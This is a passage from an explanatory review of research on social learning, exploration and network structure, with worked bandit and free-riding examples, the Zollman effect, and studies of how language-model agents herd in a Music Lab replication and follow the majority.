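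If the royal family didn't exist and people watched only those beside them, the group would be certain to learn that the new arm is better. Bala and Goyal explain this with what they call locally independent people, who have no neighbours in common. Each such person who starts out optimistic enough has at least some probability λ of seeing results good enough to stay with the best arm forever. One is sufficient, because the good results eventually spread to everyone else. With *k* such people, the probability of failure is therefore at most

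$$(1-\lambda)^k$$

If λ is 10%, ten of them lower this limit to 35%, and 50 lower it to about 0.5%. The argument fails if there is a royal family, because everyone then has neighbours in common and the same bad luck can discourage them all.

A royal family does less damage if some people are so optimistic that almost no evidence could discourage them, or if a single result can be arbitrarily convincing. Optimism also matters without a royal family. Banihashem and colleagues (2023) point out that Bala and Goyal's assumptions about beliefs would also make greedy learning work well in a group where everyone sees everything. The good outcome on the line therefore can't be due entirely to the shape of the network.

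Looking further ahead doesn't always help either. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) found that a royal family can keep even strategic people from learning the truth when private signals are bounded. In *Learning in Networks*, Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested large networks of real people, who guessed repeatedly after seeing their neighbours' guesses. Networks with a royal family were more likely to hold on to a wrong consensus. Participants saw guesses but not rewards, so the experiment supports the idea that a few highly visible people can mislead a group, but doesn't test whether they stop it from exploring.

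Someone whom everyone watches can also help, if that person explores. Kolla, Jagannathan and Gopalan (2016), in *Collaborative Learning of Stochastic Bandits over a Social Network*, analysed networks of agents that all run UCB1 on their own and their neighbours' results. Regret grows only logarithmically in any such network, but the total depends on who sees whom. If 100 agents all see one another, the upper bound on their combined regret is about the same as for one agent alone. If 99 of them see only a central hub, the bound is about 99 times as high. The hub learns from everyone else's tests, so it can stop testing the worse arms early, and the others then have to test those arms themselves.

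Kolla and colleagues' remedy is a policy called Follow Your Leader, in which the hub explores using everyone's results and the others copy its choices. For a network of *m* agents, this cuts total regret by a factor of about *m*. The copiers do well without exploring because the hub keeps testing the alternatives when it needs to.

### When greedy learning works

In some problems, people learn enough about the neglected arm without setting out to explore it. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when this happens for problems with finitely many possible sets of average rewards. It depends on whether learning the true average of a worse arm would be enough to show that it is worse.

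Suppose people know that two arms' averages add up to 1. A group that settles on an arm paying 0.4 will soon realize that the other pays 0.6, and switch. In the example at the start of this section, nothing connects the two arms, so a group that knows the worse arm pays 0.5 can't tell whether the other pays 0.6 or 0.4. Slivkins and colleagues call the second possibility a decoy, meaning a false picture of the world in which the group's current choice is best and which the results of that choice can never disprove. If a decoy exists, greedy learners who start with one trial of each arm have some chance of getting stuck on the worse arm forever. If none exists, their regret grows at most logarithmically.

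The chance of getting stuck may be tiny, since the proof shows only that it is above zero. But Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost every problem where rewards follow a straight-line formula across the arms, or where people know only that similar arms give similar rewards. Greedy learning succeeds only on easy problems, because nearly any sensible algorithm does well when there are no decoys.

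Differences between people can take the place of deliberate exploration. Suppose doctors choose between two drugs, and each drug's benefit changes linearly with the patient's age. Drug B has looked worse for most patients but better for the oldest. Greedy doctors, who always prescribe what looks best, will give B to the oldest patients, and the linear relationship lets them use those results to estimate how well B works for everyone else. Bandit researchers call information such as the patient's age a context. Greedy learning works well when contexts vary enough and a formula such as this linear one links them.

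Both conditions seem necessary. If the patients are too alike, B may never look best for anyone. If doctors know only that similar patients respond similarly, results from 80-year-olds reveal little about 30-year-olds, and greedy learning fails in almost every case. This may partly explain the mixed results that Slivkins and colleagues note in large experiments with greedy algorithms.

Greedy learning also does well when many arms are nearly as good as the best. This happens, for example, when there are far more than √*T* arms, where *T* is the number of rounds, and their average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For 10,000 rounds, that means many more than 100 arms. With 1,000 arms, about 50 would average at least 0.95. Bad luck will make people give up on some of these, but probably not all 50, and any one of them is nearly as good as the best.

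Adding arms doesn't help if only one arm is good. Banihashem and colleagues (2023) show that when all the other arms are equally inferior, the guaranteed minimum chance of lock-in rises with their number, up to a limit of one half. Each additional inferior arm might have a lucky start and keep the group from ever trying the good one.

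## Do better-connected learners explore less, and do they end up worse off?

People who look further ahead than a greedy learner sometimes explore on purpose, but they are more tempted to free-ride on other people's tests when they can see more of one another's results. Better connections can therefore reduce exploration, but they also spread discoveries, so a group that explores less may still earn more.

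### Waiting for somebody else to test

In Bolton and Harris's model, players are tempted to free-ride but also have a motive to test now, because a test can lead others to test sooner. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, use a simpler model in which the damage from free-riding is easy to measure. Players divide their time between a safe arm, which pays a steady amount, and a risky arm, which is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. A good risky arm pays out at random moments and earns more than the safe arm on average, while a bad one never pays. All actions and results are public, so the first payout proves to everyone that the risky arm is good. Until then, testing makes the players steadily more pessimistic, and at some point they stop testing.

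If *N* players cooperated, they would give up when the chance that the risky arm is good had fallen to

$$p^*_N = \frac{\mu s}{(\mu+N)(g-s)+\mu s}$$

Here *s* is the safe arm's payoff, *g* is a good risky arm's average payoff, and μ is the players' discount rate divided by the rate at which a good risky arm produces payoffs. If *g* is twice *s* and μ is 1, the formula simplifies to 1/(*N* + 2). A lone player gives up on the risky arm when the chance that it is good falls to 33%, while ten cooperating players continue until that chance falls to about 8%.

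Self-interested players give up on the risky arm once they put the chance that it is good at 33%, whether there are ten of them or a thousand. If that chance starts at 50%, they abandon a good arm half the time, whereas ten cooperating players would do so one time in 11. Adding self-interested players divides the testing among more of them but doesn't increase the total.

This happens because whoever tests last can expect no further information from the others, so they face the same decision as someone alone. The encouragement that Bolton and Harris found is missing here because only a payout would bring the other players back to the risky arm, and after a payout there is nothing left to learn. Players can do better by taking turns. If the turns keep getting shorter, no player is ever the last to test, and Keller and colleagues show that total testing can then come close to the cooperative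 amount, though it still takes longer than it would if everyone cooperated.

### A worked example with two agents

In these models, everyone sees everything. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (Manso and Pourbabaee, 2026) instead varies the chance that an agent sees another's result. In its simplest case, two agents choose twice between a safe option that yields nothing and a risky option that can yield a gain or a loss. After the first choice, each agent sees the other's result with probability *p*.

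Suppose, for example, that a success earns 100 points and a failure loses 50. The risky option succeeds 60% of the time if it is good and always fails if it is bad. Both agents think there is a 48% chance that it is good. The example adds up the points from the two periods, weighting them equally.

Trying the risky option in the first period loses 6.8 points on average, since a good option earns 40 per try and a bad one loses 50. But the try has a 28.8% chance of succeeding, and success proves that the option is good, which makes it worth 40 points in the second period. The information is therefore worth about 11.5 points, so an agent alone explores and gains 4.7 points on average.

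Now suppose the other agent explores too and its result is always visible. If the option is good, there is a 60% chance that the other agent's try will prove it, and the agent's own try would then add nothing. That cuts the value of the agent's own try by 60%, from 11.5 points to 4.6. This is less than the 6.8 points it would give up by trying, so the agent does better to wait.

If an agent sees the other's result with probability *p*, its own test is worth 11.5 × (1 − 0.6*p*) points. This is more than 6.8 when *p* is below about 0.68, so both agents explore when *p* is below that value and only one explores when it is above.

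In general, both agents explore if their initial belief that the option is good is higher than

$$\bar{\pi} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta\left[1+\alpha+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,v\,(1-p\beta)\right]}$$

where α is the loss from a failure as a share of the gain from a success (0.5 in the example), β is the chance that a good option succeeds (0.6), δ is the weight on the second period (0.5, which leaves 0.5 for the first), and *v* is what a good option earns per try, again as a share of the gain from a success (0.4). Connectivity enters only through 1 − *p*β, the chance that an agent has not already learned from the other that a good option is good. With these numbers, the threshold rises from 0.44 when the agents never see each other's results to 0.50 when they always do. It passes the agents' belief of 0.48 when *p* is about 0.68.

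A planner would have both agents explore even when all results are visible. There is a 40% chance that the first agent's try fails to reveal a good option, so the second try is worth 4.6 points to each agent, or 9.2 in total. That is more than the 6.8 points the second agent would lose by trying, but the second agent waits because its own gain would be only 4.6.

### Exploring less but earning more

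The table shows the two agents' combined payoff as their results become more visible.

| Chance of seeing the other's result | Who explores | Combined payoff | Payoff if both explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 0.50 | Both | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 0.68 | Both | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| 0.70 | One | 12.8 | 15.9 |
| 1 | One | 16.2 | 18.7 |

When the second agent stops exploring, the combined payoff falls by about a fifth. It then rises as the remaining explorer's result becomes easier to see, and passes its earlier peak once *p* reaches about 0.96. Two agents who see everything explore half as much as two isolated agents but earn over 70% more, though still less than the planner could get for them.

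But when all results are visible, the agent who explores expects 4.7 points and the one who waits expects 11.5, so each would rather wait while the other explores. If they can't agree on who should explore, each may decide at random. Manso and Pourbabaee call this a symmetric mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which both agents explore with the same probability and neither could gain by changing its own.

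That probability is 0.68/*p* in the example, for any *p* above 0.68. It falls to 68% when all results are visible, which leaves a 10% chance that nobody explores, but the combined payoff stays at 15.7 throughout. Agents randomize only if waiting and exploring have the same expected payoff, which requires a 68% chance that the other agent explores and its result is seen. As results become easier to see, exploration therefore falls by just enough to cancel the benefit.

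Something similar happens in a very large population where people have randomly chosen neighbours. With the same payoffs and beliefs, everyone explores as long as the average person has fewer than about 0.88 neighbours. Beyond that, the share of explorers shrinks so that the average person still has 0.88 neighbours who explore. If people have ten neighbours on average, 9% of the population explores. The average payoff rises from 4.7 points in isolation to 7.9 and stays there however many links are added. The sudden drop seen with two agents disappears because one person more or less makes no difference to a large population.

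Manso and Pourbabaee find that connectivity reduces exploration without making large populations worse off, but people miss most of the benefit that better connections could have brought. With ten neighbours each, a planner would have about 44% of people explore. The average payoff under their formulas would then be about 15.2 points, nearly twice what self-interested people get.

People are more willing to explore when they are less sure how many results they will see, even if the expected number is the same, because they might see none. If results travel along whole chains of acquaintances, free-riding can increase abruptly as the average number of links rises. When successes are rare, most of the increase happens around an average of one link per person, where random links begin to join a large share of the population into one group.

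### Why a middling density can be best

A two-period model leaves little room for delay, which is one of the main drawbacks of a sparse network. In *Experimentation in Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2024), people can test a new technology for as long as they like. They see their neighbours' successes but not how hard the neighbours are trying. As in the model of Keller and colleagues, one success proves that the technology works.

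Denser networks always produce less information in this model, but people are best off at an intermediate density. In one of the paper's examples, testing costs 3 per unit of time, each success is worth 4, and people initially believe there is a 70% chance that the technology works. The average person's long-run payoff then depends on the network as follows.

| Network | Payoff per person |
|---|---|
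| Everyone works alone | 0.39 |
| An endless line, with two neighbours each | 0.80 |
| A very large group in which everyone sees everyone | 0.80 |
| A very large group of intermediate density | 1.20 |

The line and the fully connected group do equally well. People in the line always learn eventually whether the technology works, but information spreads slowly between them. The fully connected group learns almost at once, but the whole group does only as much testing as a single person would, so it gives up on a working technology 43% of the time, however large it is.

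Intermediate density here means that each person's number of neighbours grows with the population but shrinks as a share of it. For example, each person might have a thousand neighbours in a population of a million. Such a network is sparse enough that people still test for themselves and dense enough that successes spread quickly. Each person needs to test only very briefly, so nobody loses much by testing.

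A learner's position in the network also affects how much it explores. Suppose one person, the hub, is connected to everyone, and the others are connected only to the hub. If people start out fairly doubtful and the group is large, the hub does no testing and only passes on what the others discover. A self-interested hub has the least reason to explore because it sees the most results. Under Kolla and colleagues' policy for cooperating agents, by contrast, the hub explored on everyone's behalf.

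Some evidence of this trade-off comes from shale gas companies. Fetter and colleagues (2020), cited by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, found that better disclosure of the chemicals used in drilling increased learning between firms but reduced innovation.

Neither Manso and Pourbabaee nor Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that people would be better off in isolation. As people gain more neighbours, the average payoff levels off in Manso and Pourbabaee's large population, but in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's it rises further and falls only once neighbours make up a substantial share of the population.

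### The Zollman effect

Learners free-ride only if they look ahead and care about what they themselves lose by exploring, and copies of one AI model may or may not have that motive. But connections can also reduce exploration among learners that don't act strategically.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) showed this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, using Bala and Goyal's greedy learners to represent scientists. For example, ten doctors might have to choose between two drugs. They know the old drug works for 50% of patients. The new one works for 50.1%, but they know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug currently seems better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and their neighbours'. If all ten go back to the old drug, nobody gathers more evidence on the new one.

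If every doctor sees every result, the group settles on the better drug in about 89% of simulations. If the doctors form a ring and see only the results of the two beside them, the group does so in about 97%, but takes longer to settle.

The new drug is only slightly better than the old one, so about 46% of 1,000-patient batches make it look worse. When all ten doctors see the same results, a run of misleading batches can make them all abandon the new drug at once. In a ring, only a few doctors see any one batch, so at least one is likely to keep using the new drug long enough for better results to come in. Bala and Goyal's royal family did harm for the same reason, by exposing everyone to the same misleading results.

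Zollman believed that sparse networks would be more reliable whatever parameter values he chose. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested this with at least 10,000 simulations for each of many combinations of values. The paper calls the ring's advantage over the fully connected network the Zollman effect, and finds that it is noticeable only when learning is hard.

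With ten doctors and 1,000 patients per round, the ring's advantage is less than two percentage points if the new drug works for 51% of patients, and it disappears at 52.5%. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 patients makes the new drug look worse than the old one only about 5% of the time, so both networks nearly always find the better drug. The ring's advantage grows if doctors treat fewer patients per round, because they then change their minds based on less evidence.

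Larger groups also benefit less from having fewer connections. When the new drug works for 50.1% of patients and there are 100 doctors, the fully connected group is right in 99.12% of simulations and the ring is right in all of them. But the ring takes about 100 times as long to reach agreement, averaging 1,977 rounds compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

The effect is also strongest where a mistake matters least for each patient. If the drugs' success rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, choosing the wrong one means one fewer success per 1,000 patients. Those losses can still add up over a very long time, but a group with a limited number of patients might lose more by waiting for the learners in the ring to agree.

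However, in Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, sparse networks always ended up at least as accurate as dense ones. The groups most at risk from dense connections were small, received little data and faced options of similar quality. Some real groups are like that. Rosenstock and colleagues mention an experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) in which people searched for high payoffs, and less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was difficult.

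### Deliberate exploration changes the result

A ring helps greedy doctors because it accidentally keeps some of them using the new drug. Doctors who explored on purpose would need the ring less. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016) simulated learners who usually choose the option with the better average but sometimes deliberately try the other one. Among groups of eight, those that rarely explored did better in a ring, and those that explored often did better when everyone saw all the results.

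Rosenstock and colleagues found the same pattern in their version, where learners explored 5% of the time in one condition and 35% in the other. The network again made little difference once the better option was easy to recognize. With enough exploration, a dense network no longer causes a group to abandon an option too early, and its speed becomes a clear advantage.

Instead of hiding results from its members, a group can therefore ask some of them to keep testing the option that looks worse, or require a minimum amount of evidence before anyone drops it. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer such remedies because everyone can still use all the data. They note that it would be odd to restrict information in the cases where good information is hardest to get. Stubborn members can help too. In a second set of simulations in 2010, Zollman found that giving scientists more extreme initial beliefs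 also kept their opinions diverse for longer.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently different remedies work by keeping several solutions in use while a group is still deciding. Habit, communication errors and sparse networks can all do this. The diversity has to be temporary, because a group that never agrees never gets the full benefit of its best solution.

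Wanting to fit in has the opposite effect. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) gave Zollman's simulated scientists a small reward for each neighbour who made the same choice and a small penalty for each who didn't. If both are worth 0.01 and all the neighbours use the old method, a scientist with two neighbours will use the new method only if it looks better by more than 0.04. A scientist with ten neighbours needs a difference of more than 0.20. Conformity generally made the simulated communities less likely to agree on the truth, and in some networks it permanently split them into groups with different beliefs and practices.

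These scientists could see all their neighbours' data, so they were not in an information cascade. They might believe the new method was better and still not use it, and then they produced no further evidence for anyone else. The problem was different in Dasaratha and He's experiment, where people on dense networks did worse because they counted the same evidence more than once.

### It depends on whom people copy

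Testing two drugs is a different problem from designing something new, where there may be thousands of possible solutions and the difficulty is finding a good one. Researchers often picture this kind of problem as a hilly landscape in which each point is a solution and its height is the payoff. Someone who only takes small steps uphill may get stuck at the top of a low hill, and if everyone copies that person, the whole group will be stuck there too.

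Studies of such problems have produced conflicting results on whether more connections help a group. Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated groups in which people copied the most successful person they could see. In the long run, groups whose members saw only nearby people found better solutions than fully connected groups. Mason and Watts (2012), however, ran an experiment with people on eight different networks and found that groups did better on networks that spread information faster.

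Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) offer an explanation in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*. They simulated 100 agents searching for the best string of 15 digits, where each digit's contribution to the payoff depended on other digits. In every round, each agent looked at the solutions of a few contacts and considered either the one with the highest payoff ("best member") or the most common one ("conformity"), depending on the rule it followed. The agent adopted this solution only if it had a higher payoff than its own. Otherwise, the agent changed one of its own digits and kept the change if it raised the payoff.

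On a problem with many local peaks, slower networks found better solutions when agents copied the best member, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but faster networks did better when agents copied the most common solution, as in Mason and Watts's experiment. Both results held when each agent looked at three contacts per round.

When agents copy the best member, a fast network spreads the first good solution to everyone before anyone has had time to find a better one, so a slower network helps by delaying agreement. Solutions spread more slowly when agents copy the most common one, because it is often no better than an agent's own, and the agent then goes back to searching for itself. Since these agents already search a lot, they gain more from a network that spreads discoveries quickly.

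The number of contacts an agent consults matters for a similar reason. Agents that looked at three contacts eventually found better solutions than agents that looked at nine, whichever rule they used. A small sample often misses the best or most common solution, so the agent keeps searching. Conformity based on three contacts gave the best long-run results of all the rules tested, and it beat copying the best member on every network. It also beat searching alone, where agents found many new solutions but had no way to spread them.

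On an easy problem with one peak, every rule eventually led to the best solution, and copying the most successful member was the fastest. That rule also did best early on in the hard problem, so a group with little time may be right to use it.

"Conformity" is a slightly misleading name here, because these agents never adopted a popular solution that had a lower payoff than their own, whereas Weatherall and O'Connor's scientists sometimes gave up a better option to fit in. People who copy the majority without checking the payoff might do much worse. The explanation of Mason and Watts's result is only plausible, because Barkoczi and Galesic don't know exactly which rules the participants followed, but their simulations show that a difference in copying rules would be enough to produce the disagreement.

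So we can't tell from a network's density alone whether a group explores too little. In a handbook chapter, Zollman (2025) concludes that there is no simple relationship between networks and belief, and that very different networks can suit different learning problems.

### When the best option changes

All these models assume that the best option stays the best, so a group that has found it can stop exploring without any loss. If the options change, even a group that chose correctly can get stuck with a worse one, because nobody is using the alternative when it becomes better.

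Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2023), in *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, study this with two options whose payoffs always differ by the same amount. At random times, a new coin toss decides which is better. People choose what seems best for now, and also benefit from matching their close contacts' choices.

This model has two kinds of connection. Strong links, such as those between close colleagues, let people see everything their contacts do and earn, and make them want to make the same choices. Weak links, such as those between distant acquaintances, only occasionally reveal a contact's choice and its payoff, and create no pressure to conform.

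If the environment changes quickly enough, people in networks with only strong links do little better in the long run than people choosing at random. Close contacts soon agree on one of the two options. When the other becomes better, they can notice only through an occasional mistake, and mistakes are too rare to keep up with the changes. A group that always uses the same option will be right about half the time, because each option is the better one half the time.

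Separate communities may settle on different options, so that when a different option becomes better, someone is already using it. But if there are no links between the communities, the others can't find out. Weak links let them find out without drawing everyone into the same choice.

The best network in the model has a large, strongly linked community at the centre, with weak links to many small communities around it. The small communities use different options, so the centre soon learns when a different option becomes the better one, and most people make the right choice most of the time. At any moment, some of the small communities are using the worse option, which is necessary for the network to keep observing it.

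This works only if the weak links are slow. If they passed on everything immediately, the small communities would also switch to whatever was currently best, and nobody would be left to notice the next change. Looking ahead removes the problem only if people care enough about the future. Acemoglu and colleagues show that their main results still hold for people who give the future limited weight.

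## Do language-model agents follow the crowd more than people do?

How much of the research on people applies to AI agents depends on how strongly the agents respond to one another's choices. One way to find out is to rerun an experiment that measured this in people, using language models instead.

### Music Lab

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors to a website called Music Lab. Visitors chose songs by title and band, listened to them and could then download them. Some saw no other information, so their downloads show what people choose independently. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. Each world's counts started at zero, so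 the same market ran eight times.

The experiment had two versions. In the first, songs appeared in random order beside their download counts, a condition later researchers call weak influence. In the second, which they call strong influence, the most downloaded song came first. In both versions, popular songs became more popular than they did among people who saw no counts, and which songs became popular depended more on luck.

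To measure luck, Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads between worlds. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs:

$$U=\frac{1}{48}\sum_{i=1}^{48}\;\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}\left|p_j(i)-p_k(i)\right|$$

Here *p*ⱼ(*i*) is song *i*'s share of all downloads in world *j*. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a later analysis of the same data, reports values of 0.008 under weak influence and 0.0127 under strong influence, compared with 0.004 to 0.005 for people who saw no counts. Under strong influence, then, a song's share typically differed by about 1.3 percentage points from one world to another, while the average song's share was 2.1%.

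The songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

Salganik and colleagues say that this resembles an information cascade but is not identical to one. People could listen to a song before deciding whether to download it. Krumme and colleagues found that the download counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it.

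### The same experiment with 13 language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 168,480 agents on 13 language models. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and sixteen influenced worlds of 720 agents each, eight with weak influence and eight with strong influence. The researchers used a music generator to make 48 new songs, so that no model could have come across them in training.

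Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and favourite kinds of music. It saw the 48 titles, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to the count that the next agent saw.

Besides unpredictability, Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each influenced world moved from the choices that agents on the same model made independently. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

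$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{48}p_w(i)\,\log\frac{p_w(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}$$

Here *p*_w(*i*) is a song's share of recommendations in the influenced world and *p*_ind(*i*) is its share in the independent one. The divergence is zero when every song has the same share in both worlds. Suppose there are only two songs and agents choosing independently split evenly between them. A 60–40 split in the influenced world gives a divergence of 0.02, and an 80–20 split gives 0.19. Tripling the shift from 10 to 30 percentage points raises the divergence almost tenfold, so nine times the divergence doesn't mean nine times as much copying.

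All 13 models herded, and their average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. The gap was smaller under strong influence because people reacted more than the models did to the sorted list. Sorting raised the models' divergence by about 65% and, judging from these ratios, raised people's nearly fourfold. People tend to pick whatever is near the top of a list, whereas most of the models picked about equally from every position, so some of the human herding under strong influence may have been a response to position rather than popularity.

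Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, herded much less than non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as the reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

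The models look more like people when judged by unpredictability. Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people, but reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people. Under strong influence, three of the reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people.

Hashemi and colleagues also used correlations, where 1 is a perfect match, to measure how well a song's final popularity matched its popularity in the independent world and how well the first 30 choices in a world predicted the later ones.

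| Population | Match with independent choices, weak / strong influence | Match with the first 30 choosers, weak / strong influence |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.32 / 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| Non-reasoning models | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.87 / 0.93 |

By this measure, reasoning models kept to their independent preferences as well as people did under weak influence, and better under strong influence. So whether reasoning models follow the crowd more than people do depends on the measure. Non-reasoning models followed the crowd more than people did on every measure. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted the later shares almost perfectly (0.998), while independent choices hardly predicted them (0.118).

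The last column is less useful for comparing models with people. Thirty people probably made only about 40 downloads, too few to rank 48 songs reliably, whereas 30 agents could make up to 120 recommendations. Agents choosing independently also concentrated on far fewer songs than people did, so the first 30 agents' choices would have somewhat resembled those of later agents even without influence.

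### Whether false starts correct themselves

An option that gets ahead by luck may not stay ahead. According to van de Rijt's *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), an inferior option locks in only if people keep choosing it at a rate no lower than its share of past choices.

Suppose 15% of people would choose option A if they saw nobody else's choices, but by chance 95% of the first group to arrive choose it. If each later group chooses A at a rate halfway between 15% and A's overall share so far, 55% of the second group will choose it. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share falls to 75%, so 45% of the third group will choose it. A's share keeps falling and A eventually loses its lead, even though the crowd influences every later group.

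In the experiments on people that van de Rijt reviewed, influence was nearly always too weak for lock-in. In Solomon Asch's 1950s studies, which are famous as evidence of conformity, participants said which of three lines matched another after hearing a whole group give the same obviously wrong answer. They agreed with the group 37% of the time, far below the 100% that would keep the error going. When one other person gave the right answer, they followed the majority only 9% of the time.

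Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tried to create lock-in by inverting Music Lab's popularity ranking partway through, so that the least popular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real. But the best song overtook the worst among later visitors in both worlds where their download counts had been swapped, though in one of them by a single download.

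In 15 of the 16 influenced worlds in the original Music Lab, downloads matched independent choices more closely in the second half of the downloads than in the first. Hashemi and colleagues applied the same test to the language models and found no reliable improvement. Under strong influence, the average change was close to zero. They call these results "runaway cascades", but add that a longer run might have corrected them.

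Krumme and colleagues' finding may explain the difference. If popularity affects what people try but not what they think of it, every new listener adds an independent judgement, and a poor song that many people try will fall behind better ones. The agents saw the counts again while deciding whether to recommend a song, and Hashemi and colleagues argue that popularity also made the agents' judgements more favourable. For one model, DeepSeek-R1, every log of its written reasoning included a reference to popularity.

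Agents also herded less when each one explored more. When agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, both divergence and unpredictability fell, though the main differences between models remained.

### Herding is not the same as lost reward

Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is approximate. The agents read lyrics instead of hearing music, recommended songs instead of downloading them, and had to assess exactly four. Each population ran on a single model, whereas some real groups of agents will mix models. Nobody has yet run this version of the task with people, so the changes to the task may explain some of the gap between people and models.

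The experiment also can't show that herding did any harm, only that early choices can change which songs a group ends up recommending. There is no right answer to which song is best, and the agents received no reward for choosing well. A song's "intrinsic appeal" only measures how often agents on the same model recommended it when they saw no counts.

Herding can help people find things they like. When Krumme and colleagues simulated Music Lab under strong social influence, about 39 of every 100 listens led to a download in a run of normal length. This rose to 51 in a much longer run because the download counts led more listeners to good songs. Different songs still became hits in different simulated worlds. To measure how much reward people lose by herding, researchers need options with known rewards, as in bandit experiments.

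### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, used no songs and measured how agents respond to a majority when they have almost nothing else to go on. They asked agents to choose between two options with no reason to prefer either. One agent at a time saw what all the others currently supported and chose again.

For nearly every model, the chance of choosing the first option followed the same curve:

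$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right]$$

Here *m* is the first option's lead as a share of the group, and β is the majority force. If 30 out of 50 agents support the first option, *m* is (30 − 20)/50 = 0.2. An agent with a β of 0 ignores the others and chooses at random. At a lead of 0.2, an agent with a β of 1 chooses the first option 60% of the time, about the same as that option's share of supporters, and an agent with a β of 3 chooses it 77% of the time.

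When the force is above 1, agents exaggerate a small majority, which meets van de Rijt's condition, and the lead tends to grow. Complete agreement needs a stronger force because random changes of mind keep disrupting it. The force must be at least about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In most of these models, the tendency to follow the majority weakened as groups grew, so agreement became very unlikely above a certain size. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The journal version, *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, 2026), reports the same pattern. The "human scale" in its title refers to Dunbar's number, an estimate that informal human groups reach at most about 200 people. That number describes how many relationships people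 can maintain, so it is a poor guide to how they would respond to a list of votes.

Agreement was harmless in that experiment because neither option was better. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used pairs of opinions on which a model might already have a preference. They tested nine models on 100 pairs, including "renewable energy" against "fossil fuels" and "cats" against "dogs". The curve now needed a second number, *h*, for the model's own leaning:

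$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)+1\right]$$

Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.2. An agent facing an evenly split group chooses its preferred opinion 69% of the time, so a group that starts evenly split will usually settle on that opinion. But if more than about 72% of the group starts with the other opinion, the majority's pull outweighs the agents' own preference, and the group settles at about 94% support for the opinion its members do not prefer and tends to stay there.

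A group can get stuck in this way if β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough:

$$|h|<\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}$$

When β is 2, the limit is about 0.27. A leaning of 0.3 is above that limit, so the group would recover from any starting point. An agent with that leaning would choose its preferred opinion 77% of the time when facing an even split.

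More than 60% of the opinion pairs were below this limit for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues checked the prediction by starting groups with 95% of agents holding the opinion they didn't favour. Groups below the limit generally kept that opinion, while groups above it generally returned to the one they favoured.

Temporary pressure can have a lasting effect for the same reason. The researchers added agents that always supported one opinion and later removed them. In one case, 35 such agents turned a group of 50 against its own leaning, and the group didn't turn back after they were removed. For renewable energy, even 225 of them had no lasting effect. Where the change lasted, it was a kind of lock-in without memory, since each agent saw only the current opinions and not its own previous answer.

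"Misalignment" here means only that a group settles on the opinion its members lean against, which isn't necessarily the wrong one. The agents saw only two labels and a list of supporters, with no arguments or evidence, so they may have taken following the list to be the task. Five wordings of the instructions produced the same type of curve, but β and *h* varied enough between them to change whether some groups could get stuck.

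The later paper also found that, for three newer models in groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while the agents' own leaning weakened. Larger groups may therefore get stuck more easily, even though groups of agents running the earlier models agreed less easily as they grew.

### Whether better models conform less

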